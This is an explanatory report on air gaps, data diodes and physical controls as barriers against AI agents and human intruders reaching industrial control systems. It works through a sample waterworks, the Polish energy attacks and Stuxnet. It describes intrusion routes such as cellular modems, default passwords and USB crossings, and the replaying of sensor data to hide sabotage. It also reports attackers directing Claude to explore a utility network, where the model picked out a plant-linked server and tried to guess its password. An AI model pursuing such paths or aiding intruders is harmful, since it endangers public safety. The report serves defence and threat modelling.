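# Air gaps, data diodes and non-networked controls as barriers to AI access

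## How industrial plants are controlled and how an AI could reach them

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run physical equipment, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the turbines of a power station. An industrial control system is all the OT that measures and controls one industrial process. Office information technology (IT) handles documents, email and accounts. OT differs from IT mostly because its failures can wreck machinery, pollute a river or kill someone, rather than just lose data and time.

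For decades, industrial plants were protected from outsiders with little deliberate effort. According to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, early control systems stood alone, ran proprietary protocols and used specialised hardware. Then owners wanted production figures in the office and remote access for their engineers, and ordinary computers, operating systems and networks moved into the plant. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years or more, against three to five for IT, and owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, so a known flaw in a controller can go unfixed for a long time. A barrier that hostile messages cannot cross is appealing because it works even when the devices behind it are old and vulnerable.

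An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent that could send messages to a plant's controllers could in principle do whatever a human intruder could do there. How much either could do depends on how the plant works.

### One control loop

A hypothetical small waterworks treats 100 cubic metres of water an hour at full flow, and a pump doses chlorine solution into the water to kill germs. The operator wants one gram of chlorine in every cubic metre, or 100 grams an hour. The solution in the storage tank contains 100 grams of chlorine per litre, so the pump has to deliver one litre an hour, and its maximum is ten.

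A programmable logic controller (PLC) runs the pump. This is a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors according to a stored program. It also holds a setpoint, the value that someone has told it to maintain, here 1 gram per cubic metre. A flow meter at the inlet measures how much water is coming, and the PLC works out the pump rate:

pump rate (litres per hour) = flow (cubic metres per hour) × setpoint (grams per cubic metre) ÷ strength of the solution (grams per litre)

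At full flow that gives 100 × 1 ÷ 100 = 1 litre an hour. If the flow drops to 60 cubic metres, the pump slows to 0.6 litres an hour. Further down the pipe, a second sensor, a chlorine analyser, measures the chlorine in the water. Chlorine solution weakens in storage, so the analyser may show 0.9 instead of the intended 1.0, and the program then speeds up the pump slightly until the reading reaches 1.0. Engineers call the calculation from the flow meter feedforward control and the correction from the analyser feedback control.

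NIST describes this arrangement in general terms as a control loop: a sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, switch, motor or pump) changes the process. Loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. The chlorine loop runs on a few wires between a cabinet and a pipe and needs no connection outside the building, which is why a plant can be isolated. But NIST notes that many older systems lack password protection and encryption. A PLC of that kind will accept a new setpoint from whoever can get a message to it.

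### The parts around the loop

Operators monitor and adjust the loop from a screen called the human-machine interface, which shows flow, chlorine and pump rate and accepts new setpoints. To change how the PLC calculates, engineers use the engineering workstation, the computer on which they write PLC programs and from which they load them. A server called the data historian stores every reading so that the utility can prove to a regulator what it put in the water at a given time. The office network, which handles email, billing and reports, also uses these readings, and its connection to the plant is usually the plant's first link to the outside.

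A safety instrumented system is a separate set of sensors and controllers that shuts a process down when it nears a dangerous state. In the example, a second chlorine analyser feeds its own small controller, which cuts power to the dosing pump when chlorine passes 3 grams per cubic metre. NIST associates such systems with chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites, and a real water works of this size might have something simpler. Designers used to keep the safety system physically separate from everything else. Some newer products let it exchange information with the main control system, or combine both in a single device, which is convenient but reduces the separation.

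Engineers commonly arrange plant control systems in levels, following the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other US and foreign agencies, uses the same levels to show where AI is or might be used. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, appear mainly at the top. At lower levels, the AI is typically a small statistical model that makes predictions from sensor data.

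| Purdue level | In the example water works | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Flow meter, chlorine analysers, dosing pump | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLC, controller of the safety system | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Operator's screen | Models that warn of early equipment faults |
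| 3: site-wide supervision | Data historian, engineering workstation | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, reports | AI agents and language models for office work, analysis of plant data |

Firewalls between the levels pass or block network traffic according to rules. NIST advises rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. Many plants add a buffer network between the office and the plant, where the two sides can exchange data without a direct connection. An intruder who starts from an office email account then has to get through several barriers, but each one is designed to let some traffic through.

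Many real plants do not match the table. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reported that attackers hit more than 100 internet-exposed systems at American water and wastewater utilities in July 2026. Most were PLCs, and many were connected directly to cellular modems with no firewall or gateway in between, so attackers could reach them without passing through the table's upper levels. Utilities use these modems so that engineers don't have to drive to distant pumping stations. CISA (2026) warned that the modems may be missing from a utility's records, since operators, vendors and contractors all install them, and said that even well-run utilities should check. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the United States has 152,000 public water systems and that, according to experts, they often lack defences.

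### Reading, commanding and reprogramming

"Access" to a plant can mean reading its data, sending it commands or changing a controller's program, and these allow very different things.

Someone with read access to the example works can see the flow, the chlorine level, the pump rate, the setpoint and the alarm limits, but cannot adjust the pump. Reading still helps an attacker prepare. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a warning from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies about attacks on a family of industrial controllers, assesses that the attackers were reading data from plants to understand them and prepare for later interference. An intruder who has watched the water works for a month knows when the flow is lowest and which reading trips the safety system. CISA adds that network diagrams, logic diagrams and schematics stay useful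 to an attacker for years, so a leak is hard to undo.

Command access means using the functions that the program already offers, such as changing a setpoint or switching a pump on or off. The program limits what these commands can do. Suppose the PLC accepts only chlorine setpoints between 0.5 and 2 grams per cubic metre. It rejects a request for 10, while a request for 2 doubles the dose, which is undesirable but still below the level at which the safety system acts. Switching the pump off is worse, because the water then leaves the works without disinfection and a safety system that responds only to high chlorine levels does not intervene.

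Anyone who can change the program can remove those bounds. The new program might run the pump at its full 10 litres an hour, which puts 10 grams of chlorine into each cubic metre of water at full flow and 20 at half flow. It might also send a steady reading of 1.0 to the operator's screen. NIST lists both modified control software and false information that hides unauthorised changes among the incidents a plant should expect. The safety system, which has its own analyser, is the remaining barrier, provided that the intruder cannot reprogram it too. That risk is serious because the controllers that NSA names as targets include Siemens models built for safety functions.

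The July attacks on water utilities show that intruders can do considerable damage without directly altering the treatment process. They changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords. The FBI received reports from utilities in at least seven states and said that operators lost the ability to monitor and control their equipment, which disrupted some water operations. CISA reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. At the example works, the PLC would probably have kept dosing at its last setpoint while the operator's screen went dead, and someone would have had to stand by the pump with a test kit. Changing a password leaves the control program unchanged, so it counts as command access, which includes commands to the controller as well as to the pump.

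### Three roles for an AI

An AI could affect a plant as an intruder acting on its own, as a tool used by human attackers, or as software the operator has installed.

People who study loss of control over AI worry that an agent could break into a plant without anyone asking it to. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, wrote in *AI in the Breach* (2026) that its investigations of real attacks show no AI autonomously compromising and disrupting infrastructure. That finding covers only attacks up to that point, so it leaves open what a stronger agent could do if it tried.

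Attackers already use AI routinely as a tool. In the campaign against Siemens controllers, NSA found attackers using AI to write their attack scripts, which sharply cuts the skill and time required. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) quotes Brian Proctor, head of the industrial security firm Frenos, on the warning: "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time." AI can also pick targets inside a network that people have chosen to attack. In January 2026, attackers who had broken into the office network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, set Anthropic's model Claude to explore it. Dragos found no sign that they had set out to reach the plant or knew much about control systems. Claude itself identified a server linking the office network to the plant side as a valuable target. Its attempts to guess the password failed, and Dragos saw no evidence that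 anyone reached the plant side.

An AI can also reach a plant without breaking in, as part of installed software. A vendor might sell the example waterworks a model that predicts how much chlorine the water will need tomorrow. If the model shows its forecast to an operator, who then types in a setpoint, it has read access and can influence the plant only through its advice. If it writes the setpoint itself, it has command access from the start. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. The agencies advise owners to send data out of the plant to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant, and to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop.

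Barriers work in mostly the same way against an AI acting alone and an AI used as a tool by human attackers. Both start outside the plant and need a command path, meaning any route, networked or not, by which a message from outside can change what equipment does. Cutting the only cable stops remote commands from a person or a model. Human attackers can also carry a USB stick through a gate, while an AI acting alone would have to get somebody to do that for it. An AI installed in the plant starts inside, so a barrier at the plant's edge does not restrict the access its owner has granted.

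### Isolating the plant

Either the AI or the plant can be isolated. An AI's developers could run it on computers with no outside connection and monitor what goes in and out. This would protect every plant from that model, but it fails if one copy gets out or one developer doesn't take these precautions. A plant's owner can isolate the plant without anyone else's cooperation. This protects only that plant, but it works against all AI models and human intruders. The subject here is plant isolation.

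Owners can use three barriers, alone or in combination. An air gap leaves no wired or wireless connection between the plant and other systems, so data passes only when a person carries it. A data diode is hardware that carries data in only one direction, usually out of the plant. A non-networked control works through its physical arrangement and accepts no messages from a network. For example, an interlock prevents an action unless a physical condition is met. Some controllers have a similar but simpler safeguard, a mode switch that someone has to turn by hand. In July, the FBI (2026) advised owners of Rockwell controllers to set this switch to "run".

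The barriers affect different kinds of access. At the example works, an air gap would prevent reading, commanding and reprogramming over the network, but it would also cut off the office's live figures. A data diode pointing outwards would let the office keep those figures while blocking commands and new programs from the office side. Replacing the dosing pump with one that can deliver at most two litres an hour would not block any messages. An intruder could still completely reprogram the PLC, but at full flow the water would contain at most 2 grams of chlorine per cubic metre.

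## Air gaps: what counts as disconnected

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), also known as RFC 4949, gives the standard definition of an air gap, which NIST's online glossary repeats. Two systems have an air gap between them if "they are not connected physically" and "any logical connection is not automated". The second condition means that data crosses only when a person moves it. In Shirey's example, someone carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

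The wording leaves some doubt about whether radio links count as connections. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) is a reply to a colleague on an internet security mailing list who had proposed adding "or wirelessly" to the first condition. The addition makes sense because a cellular link can carry a new setpoint to a PLC, just as a cable can. "Air gap" here therefore means no wired or wireless connection.

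The definition also concerns two particular systems, but calling a plant "air-gapped" names only one of them. The example waterworks could have no connection to its billing office and still have one to its chlorine supplier, who checks the tank level over a cellular link. If the supplier's network reaches the internet, the waterworks has a path to the internet too. An owner who wants to know whether the plant is disconnected has to trace every link that leaves the site and find out what each one connects to.

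### Arrangements that resemble an air gap

A firewall fails both conditions because the cable runs through it and permitted traffic passes without anyone's involvement. The firewall at the waterworks might let only the historian's readings through to the office, but this rule is a setting, and an intruder who takes over the firewall can change it.

Segmentation divides a network into parts, often with virtual local area networks (VLANs), in which the same switches carry all the traffic and their configuration keeps the groups apart. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), published a guide to isolating vital systems in July with CISA, the FBI and other partners. The guide rates such controls as only minimally effective and accepts them as a stopgap. It defines physical separation as meaning that the plant shares no switches, routers or computers with other networks, and that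 no one on a less critical network can control the plant's backup power. The backup power requirement goes beyond Shirey's definition, but it is justified because someone on the office network who can turn off a plant's electricity can stop the plant even if no data cable connects it to the office.

In a buffer network between the office and plant networks, a server passes data along automatically. An intruder has to take over that server before going further, so the buffer adds a step to the intruder's path but does not close it.

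Whether a plant with remote login normally off counts as disconnected depends on how the login is turned off. If software disables it, the connection still exists and a command can enable it again. If a technician has to plug in a cable by hand, the plant has an air gap except while the cable is plugged in.

### Hard cases

Suppose the maker of the dosing pump has installed a telephone modem in the cabinet at the waterworks so that its staff can diagnose faults remotely. The modem is not on the utility's network diagram and nobody has dialled in for years, but there is no air gap because the modem would still answer a call. If the contractor unplugs the modem between visits, the air gap is restored, though the utility can confirm this only by opening the cabinet.

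A cellular router is harder to judge because its owner may reasonably say that it is not on the internet. Mobile operators sell private networks, called private APNs, that only the customer's own SIM cards can join. A search of public internet addresses will not find a router that uses one. The router still has an automatic wireless link to every device that the private network allows it to reach, so it fails both conditions.

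A PLC programmed from an engineer's laptop comes close to counting as disconnected. The engineer loads a program into the PLC on Monday and reads email on the same laptop on Tuesday. Nothing ever joins the PLC to the office network, and a person carries the laptop between them. But malicious code from Tuesday's email can copy itself into the plant the next time the laptop is plugged in, even though the engineer chose to transfer only the file they meant to bring. This setup is most usefully described as an air gap with a badly controlled crossing. USB drives cross air gaps in the same way, which is how Stuxnet reached its target. If the laptop's Wi-Fi stays on while it is cabled to the PLC, the laptop joins the two networks and there is no longer an air gap.

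In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels for the grid, and found communication equipment that the product documents did not list. They had also found undocumented cellular radios in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Such a device could have a wireless connection that its owner didn't know about, even if the owner had kept it off every network. The evidence is thin, because Reuters relied on two unnamed people, did not name the manufacturers and could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The US Department of Energy said that undocumented functions might have no malicious purpose. To be used for sending commands, a radio would also need a working network subscription and a route to the parts that control power. Still, no network diagram or policy would reveal a hidden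 radio, so the only way to rule one out is to open the equipment or listen for its transmissions.

### How often the gap is missing

The best-known evidence dates from May 2011, when Sean McGurk, who ran the US Department of Homeland Security's cyber operations centre, told a House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments at private companies, assessors had never found a control network separated from the company's business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and sometimes as many as 250. McGurk did not say how many of the owners had believed there were none, and firewalls presumably guarded some of the connections. But with an average of 11, many companies would probably have struggled to list them all.

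In January 2003, an overlooked connection let the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself across the internet within minutes, into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Staff trusted the plant's firewall, which blocked the traffic Slammer used. But according to Kevin Poulsen's account for SecurityFocus that August, a contractor had a separate line into the plant's business network that bypassed the firewall. The worm came in through the contractor's line and spread from the business network to the plant network. Operators lost a display of safety readings for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for over six. The reactor was already shut down for repairs, and older analogue instruments showed the same readings throughout. Slammer found the line by trying every address it could reach, without anyone aiming it at a nuclear plant.

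Current figures on exposed industrial systems come mostly from companies that scan the internet for devices that respond. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 hosts worldwide that run industrial control systems and are reachable from the public internet. About 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, where the address is usually registered to the telephone company, so a researcher who finds an exposed pump controller may be unable to work out whom to warn. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that exposure of industrial systems rose 4%. Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that published flaws and hacking campaigns have hardly reduced it. The exposure persists despite years of official advice, and CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to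 Operational Technology* puts removing operational technology from the public internet first on its list.

These counts are rough. SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* reported an earlier Censys total of more than 145,000, while SANS Internet Storm Center (2024) cited about 62,000 from Shadowserver, another scanning organisation. The totals depend on which devices each scanner recognises as industrial. Even counts for a single brand are hard to compare. In April 2026 Censys found 5,219 exposed Rockwell controllers, according to Paganini (2026), in *Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs*. By early August, after attackers had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, it found 4,148. Cheek (2026), in *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, explained why such counts differ, so the drop does not necessarily mean that owners disconnected a thousand controllers.

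A scan also can't measure the share of plants that are exposed, because nobody knows how many controllers are in use, and it misses everything on private networks. In a survey of 330 industrial security professionals, half of those whose organisations had an incident in the past year reported unauthorised access from outside (Christopher, 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*). That is consistent with many open paths into plants, though the respondents are not a random sample of plant owners.

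### The attacks in Poland

The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team, describes attacks on 29 December 2025 against at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The wind and solar farms were not air-gapped and did not claim to be. Each site's firewall also served as a remote-access gateway, which anyone on the internet could reach and which accepted a password with no second proof of identity. Many of the sites had divided their networks into VLANs, but this did not help because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced the division.

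The attackers then disabled the equipment that connects each site to the grid operator. Operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, and that losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At the large power station, security software blocked the program meant to erase its data.

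A second heat and power plant, which supplies about 50,000 residents, came closer to the hard cases above. Its steam turbine and process water treatment system also stopped that same morning. Maintenance was under way, and the plant first blamed the stoppage on a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska (2026) published the explanation in August, after an investigation of more than three months.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to a controller with a built-in cellular modem. The controller used a SIM card on the regional grid operator's private network, which also connected one of the wind farms. Investigators had first guessed that someone had accidentally left the controller open to the internet, but records of Polish internet addresses ruled that out. The attackers had taken over the wind farm's cellular router, searched the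 private network from there and found the plant's controller, which still had its factory password. Remote login from that network was off by default. The attackers probably switched it on through the controller's settings page, then used the controller to get into the plant.

The private network had allowed any device on it to contact any other, a setting that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes to be widespread elsewhere. To keep the systems apart, the grid operator had required control messages to travel over a serial link, a simple cable between two devices that is much harder to misuse than a normal network connection. The wind farm's router complied, but the operator had set no rules for how people administered the router. They did that through a second, ordinary network port, which was connected to the network that the attackers controlled.

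The plant's staff quickly got the turbine running again, and customers lost neither heat nor power. Every step from the internet to the turbine ran over a network, and no one had to carry anything into the building, so a sufficiently skilled AI agent could have taken the same path without human help. An actual air gap at the plant would have stopped the agent as well as the attackers. CERT Polska now advises owners who do not control such a private network to trust it no more than the internet.

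### What a gap costs

The July guide from ASD's ACSC lists three security risks of working in isolation. Systems fall behind on patches, people outside can see less of what is happening, and the plant relies more on removable media, which may carry malicious code. Missing updates also make removable media more dangerous, because many plants check USB drives before use on a dedicated scanning computer, which needs regular updates to recognise new malicious code. If that computer is isolated too, it misses more new threats over time.

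Staff who trust the barrier have less reason to hurry with patches, which does no harm until something hostile gets in. Microsoft had released the patch against Slammer six months before the worm appeared, but Davis-Besse had not installed it. A plant behind a real air gap may be years behind on patches, and anyone who gets across, by laptop or forgotten modem, will find old flaws with published instructions for exploiting them.

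A more immediate drawback is the loss of monitoring. Small utilities rarely have a security specialist on site and may pay a company to watch their networks remotely. Detection software can run entirely inside the plant, but then someone there has to read its alerts. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, dedicated OT detection tools found 38% of reported incidents and human operators noticed 20%. A plant that loses the use of these tools because of an air gap has to rely on its operators. Data diodes are meant to solve this problem by letting data out and nothing in.

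Staff can also undo an air gap by working around it. Suppose the example waterworks cuts its remote access, and its only supervisor lives 40 minutes away. After the third false alarm at two in the morning, the supervisor buys a cellular modem and connects it to the operator's screen. The utility has now replaced a known, guarded connection with an unguarded one that only the supervisor knows about. The evidence that this happens is indirect, since people seldom report their own shortcuts, but CISA's warning about unrecorded modems and the share of exposed devices on mobile networks both suggest that it does. An air gap therefore needs upkeep even when there is no attacker. ASD's ACSC tells owners to keep testing, throughout a period of isolation, whether the two sides can still reach each other.

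Air gaps can make widely spread systems too hard to run. Cheek describes how Plymouth, Minnesota, lost cellular communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations in the July 2026 attacks. With permanent air gaps at those sites, the city would never have that communication and would have to send someone to check them every day. The July guide says total physical isolation may be impractical for such networks. It recommends dedicated fibre where possible and otherwise strong encryption over lines the owner should treat as hostile. The guide calls the encrypted arrangement effective isolation, but it is not an air gap by Shirey's definition, because messages still pass automatically and anyone who takes over a device at one end can send them.

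### Disconnecting in an emergency

An owner can also keep the plant connected in normal times and prepare to disconnect it in an emergency. Governments now favour this. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators of critical infrastructure to plan for running in isolation "for weeks to months", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It responds to fears that China would sabotage Western infrastructure during a conflict over Taiwan. The Australian programme it follows has a firmer target. *CI Fortify* (2025), from ASD's ACSC, asks operators to be able to isolate vital systems for three months while keeping critical services going. The American version is not binding, but it may count against a company that ignored it and then had an incident, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure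 Resilience* (2026).

The July guide describes how disconnection might proceed at a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote access for staff who work from home, then remote access from its own offices, and then cuts every connection between the control network and other networks. It next cuts the less important links to other utilities' control systems, and finally all remaining links. The company decides in advance what event will trigger each step. It also has to build physical points where it can disconnect. The guide therefore treats separation as a precondition, because a company whose office and plant share a switch can't pull a cable that affects only one of them.

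Hidden dependencies are the main reason such plans fail. At the waterworks, the operator's screen might check passwords against a server in the office. Once someone pulls the cable, the pump keeps dosing but the operator can't log in. Clocks, backups and address lookups often depend on outside servers in the same way. ASD's ACSC recommends keeping the plan on paper and testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may not show what it needs from the others.

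Disconnecting on demand works only if someone notices the attack first. At the second Polish plant, the intruders explored the network from 18 to 25 December and struck on the 29th. Disconnecting during those eleven days would have prevented the damage, but no one saw a reason to do it. On the 29th, about an hour and a half passed between the attackers' first activity in the plant and the attack on its controllers. Staff began repairs at around 7:30, and the attackers stayed in the network until after ten. Industry as a whole does not seem much quicker. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations in the 2026 SANS survey caught 41% of incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in the two previous years. An AI agent that works faster than a human intruder would leave even less time to disconnect.

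Cutting the connection also doesn't stop malicious code that is already inside and needs no further instructions. CISA tells operators to assume that attackers will have some access to the control network when a conflict begins. A permanent gap doesn't depend on someone raising the alarm, and it gives intruders fewer chances to plant code beforehand. Disconnecting on demand is cheaper and leaves less reason for workarounds. The permanent gap looks justified for a small set of controllers that could cause a serious accident, but a tested plan to disconnect is probably the most that the owner of a pumping station 30 kilometres away will keep up.

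### Running the plant by hand

An owner's willingness to disconnect depends on whether operations can continue afterwards. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, has cited a survey finding that only 15% of organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The figure comes from the SANS survey, published on 10 November 2026, which asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could continue safely without the central control system. Zorz reports that 15% said yes, 34% said partially and 40% did not know. The remaining tenth or so presumably said no. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report by the coalition, argues that the ability to keep operating through disruption should become a central aim of American AI security policy.

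The large group of "don't knows" may be the more informative result. Only 29% of organisations test their plans for recovering from disruption at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them, according to Hinton. SANS surveyed senior security executives separately, and they were far more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the entire office network, 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% for a time under manual control. The contrast is weaker than it looks because SANS asked the executives a different question and did not disclose how many answered. Seven security vendors, several of which sell monitoring for industrial networks, sponsored the survey.

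In 2023, 56% of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident, according to the SANS Institute. This older result seems to conflict with the newer one, but having such a plan is much easier than keeping production safe for more than two days. Both fall far short of the three months that the Australian guidance asks for.

Manual operation and isolation are different conditions, so the 15% figure is also not the share of plants that could survive disconnection. If the example waterworks cuts its outside links and its PLC is sound, the chlorine loop runs as before and the operator watches it from the screen on site. Manual operation becomes necessary when the PLC or the screen is lost or can't be trusted. Someone then has to stand by the pump with a test kit around the clock, which takes 270 eight-hour shifts over 90 days.

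## Stuxnet and other malicious code that crossed air gaps

Stuxnet is a worm, a program that copies itself between computers. It was designed to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, and it is the best-documented case of sabotage across an air gap. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported, from interviews with officials, that the United States and Israel had created it. Neither government has confirmed this.

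Stuxnet had several versions. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that the oldest known version was in circulation by November 2007 and may have been in development two years earlier. Three later variants date from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. The 2007 version attacked the plant's valves, while the later ones attacked its motors and spread differently. Popular accounts often treat the versions as one and so get some important details wrong.

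### The plant at Natanz

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas inside a tall tube called a rotor. The heavier molecules collect near the wall, so the gas nearer the centre contains a little more uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs need. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so Iran piped 164 of them together in a cascade of 15 stages. Enriched gas moves towards one end of the cascade and depleted gas towards the other.

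Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the plant's design from the attack code, press footage of its control rooms and background knowledge of enrichment. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge came from an old European design and broke often. Iran coped by making centrifuges faster than they failed and building a Cascade Protection System that kept a cascade running when single machines broke down. Each centrifuge had three fast valves that could cut it off from the shared pipes when sensors picked up dangerous vibration. Cutting off several machines in one stage raised the gas pressure in the rest, so each stage also had an exhaust valve, which a pressure controller opened whenever the pressure passed a setpoint. Large Siemens PLCs ran this protection system, and smaller Siemens PLCs controlled the motors.

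Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, wrote that the control systems at Natanz had no internet connection. But engineers had to load programs into the PLCs from ordinary Windows computers, and they brought in files on USB drives. Natanz therefore had an air gap, but transfers across it were badly controlled, as with the PLC programmed from a travelling laptop.

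### Contractors or an insider

The 2007 version of Stuxnet spread only through project files, which engineers open in Siemens' software when they program a PLC. Langner concluded that someone had to install it by hand on a computer, most likely a portable engineering workstation, or pass along an infected project file on a USB stick. The 2009 version could copy itself across local networks and onto USB sticks, and infect computers that didn't have the Siemens software.

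Each copy of the later variants kept a log of the computers it had passed through, which let analysts trace the worm backwards. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* used 3,280 samples to trace about 12,000 infections to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identifies four of them as the industrial automation companies Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. Kaspersky was less certain about the fifth but thought it was probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of the IR-1 centrifuge.

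Langner believes that Stuxnet got in through contractors. Their security was weaker than the plant's, and their staff would sooner or later carry an infected laptop or USB stick on site and plug it into the most critical systems, "unchallenged by any guards". This is plausible, but none of these analyses traces an infection all the way from a contractor's office to a controller at Natanz.

It is also unclear how the worm reached the contractors. The first infection at Foolad Technic came only 12 hours after the attackers finished building that version. Kaspersky thought this was almost certainly too little time to deliver the worm by USB stick, which would leave some kind of remote break-in. Symantec had warned, however, that wrong clocks or time zones could distort such intervals. Symantec also concluded that someone had put the same infected USB stick into three computers at the fifth organisation.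 The attackers may well have used both methods.

In the rival account, which Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019, Dutch intelligence recruited an engineer as an insider at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. According to their unnamed intelligence sources, the engineer visited Natanz several times in 2007, gathered information about its systems and helped to get the code in, probably on a USB stick. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant identified the recruit as a Dutch engineer who had died in January 2009. The 2019 report had described an Iranian, so at least some of the sources' details were wrong.

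Both accounts could be true if they concern different versions. An insider in 2007 fits the version that someone had to bring in by hand, and contractors in 2009 fit the version that copied itself. In 2013, years before the reports about an insider, Langner suggested that the attackers added self-copying because they had lost direct access to the computers of authorised staff. In either case, a person with permission to be at the plant carried the code across the gap, knowingly or not.

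### Finding the target without instructions

By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It altered almost none of the industrial equipment attached to them, because it changed a PLC's program only after a series of checks.

The later variants looked for the Siemens engineering software, then for a particular type of Siemens controller with a particular communication module, connected to enough frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, reported that Symantec had narrowed the target to converters from two firms, Fararo Paya in Tehran and Vacon in Finland. Both also sell to ordinary industry, so this alone did not point to centrifuges. But the code also required the converters to have run for a long time at 807 to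 1,210 hertz, according to Softpedia's *Stuxnet Possibly Responsible for 1,000 Broken Centrifuges at Natanz*, and few machines other than enrichment centrifuges spin that fast.

After slowing the motors down, the code returned them to 1,064 hertz, a number that fits Natanz especially well. In 2008, two years before anyone discovered Stuxnet, an official whose government followed the Iranian programme had told Albright and colleagues that this was the IR-1 centrifuge's nominal frequency. It equals 63,840 revolutions per minute, close to the 63,000 that Langner gives. If someone had brought an infected laptop to the example waterworks, the worm would have copied itself onwards without affecting the chlorine pump.

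On internet-connected computers, Stuxnet contacted the attackers' servers, reported what it had found and could download new versions. Copies on the same local network could also update one another. The attackers couldn't rely on any of this beyond the air gap, so they put everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself, as Symantec found.

In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked connections to the attackers' servers, but the code inside the controllers could keep running. According to Langner, the attackers could have stopped it only by telephoning the plant's engineers and telling them to reload the controllers with clean programs. The air gap thus prevented the attackers from correcting mistakes or reacting to events, but it did not protect against code that could work without such intervention.

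### The attack on the valves

In the 2007 version, the malicious code sat in the PLC between the legitimate program and the sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. When the process met a specific combination of conditions, the code recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them back in a loop. The legitimate program and the operators' screens received the recording while the malicious code controlled the valves.

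The code then closed the valves around the centrifuges at both ends of the cascade, so gas kept flowing in but could not get out. It also cut off many of the machines in between. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5*, the code closed all three valves on 110 of the cascade's 164 centrifuges and left the other 54 open. Pressure rose in those 54, and the exhaust valves that should have opened to relieve it stayed shut. Langner is not certain how the attackers kept them shut, but thinks they altered the calibration of the pressure sensors so that the controllers would treat any reading as normal.

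More gas in a centrifuge means more force on the rotor wall. At room temperature, the gas turns solid at about 100 millibars, which would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once. The attackers seem to have deliberately avoided this by ending the attack after a fixed time or when certain conditions arose, such as pressure near the cascade's inlet reaching five times its normal value. Langner infers that they wanted rotors to wear out early and fail at other times, so that Iranian engineers would blame the machines. McDonald and colleagues judged that closing the valves would have seriously damaged both the centrifuges and the wider enrichment system. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the valve attack ever broke a centrifuge.

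### The attack on the motors

The later variants changed the speed of the rotors. In the sequence that analysts understand best, the code commanded the converters to raise the frequency to 1,410 hertz during a 15-minute attack, then returned the motors to normal. About 27 days later it commanded the converters to lower the frequency towards 2 hertz over 50 minutes, then restored it to 1,064 hertz. After another 27 days the cycle began again.

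The wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 334 metres per second at its nominal speed. Wall speed rises in proportion to frequency, so 1,410 hertz gives:

334 × 1,410 ÷ 1,064 ≈ 443 metres per second

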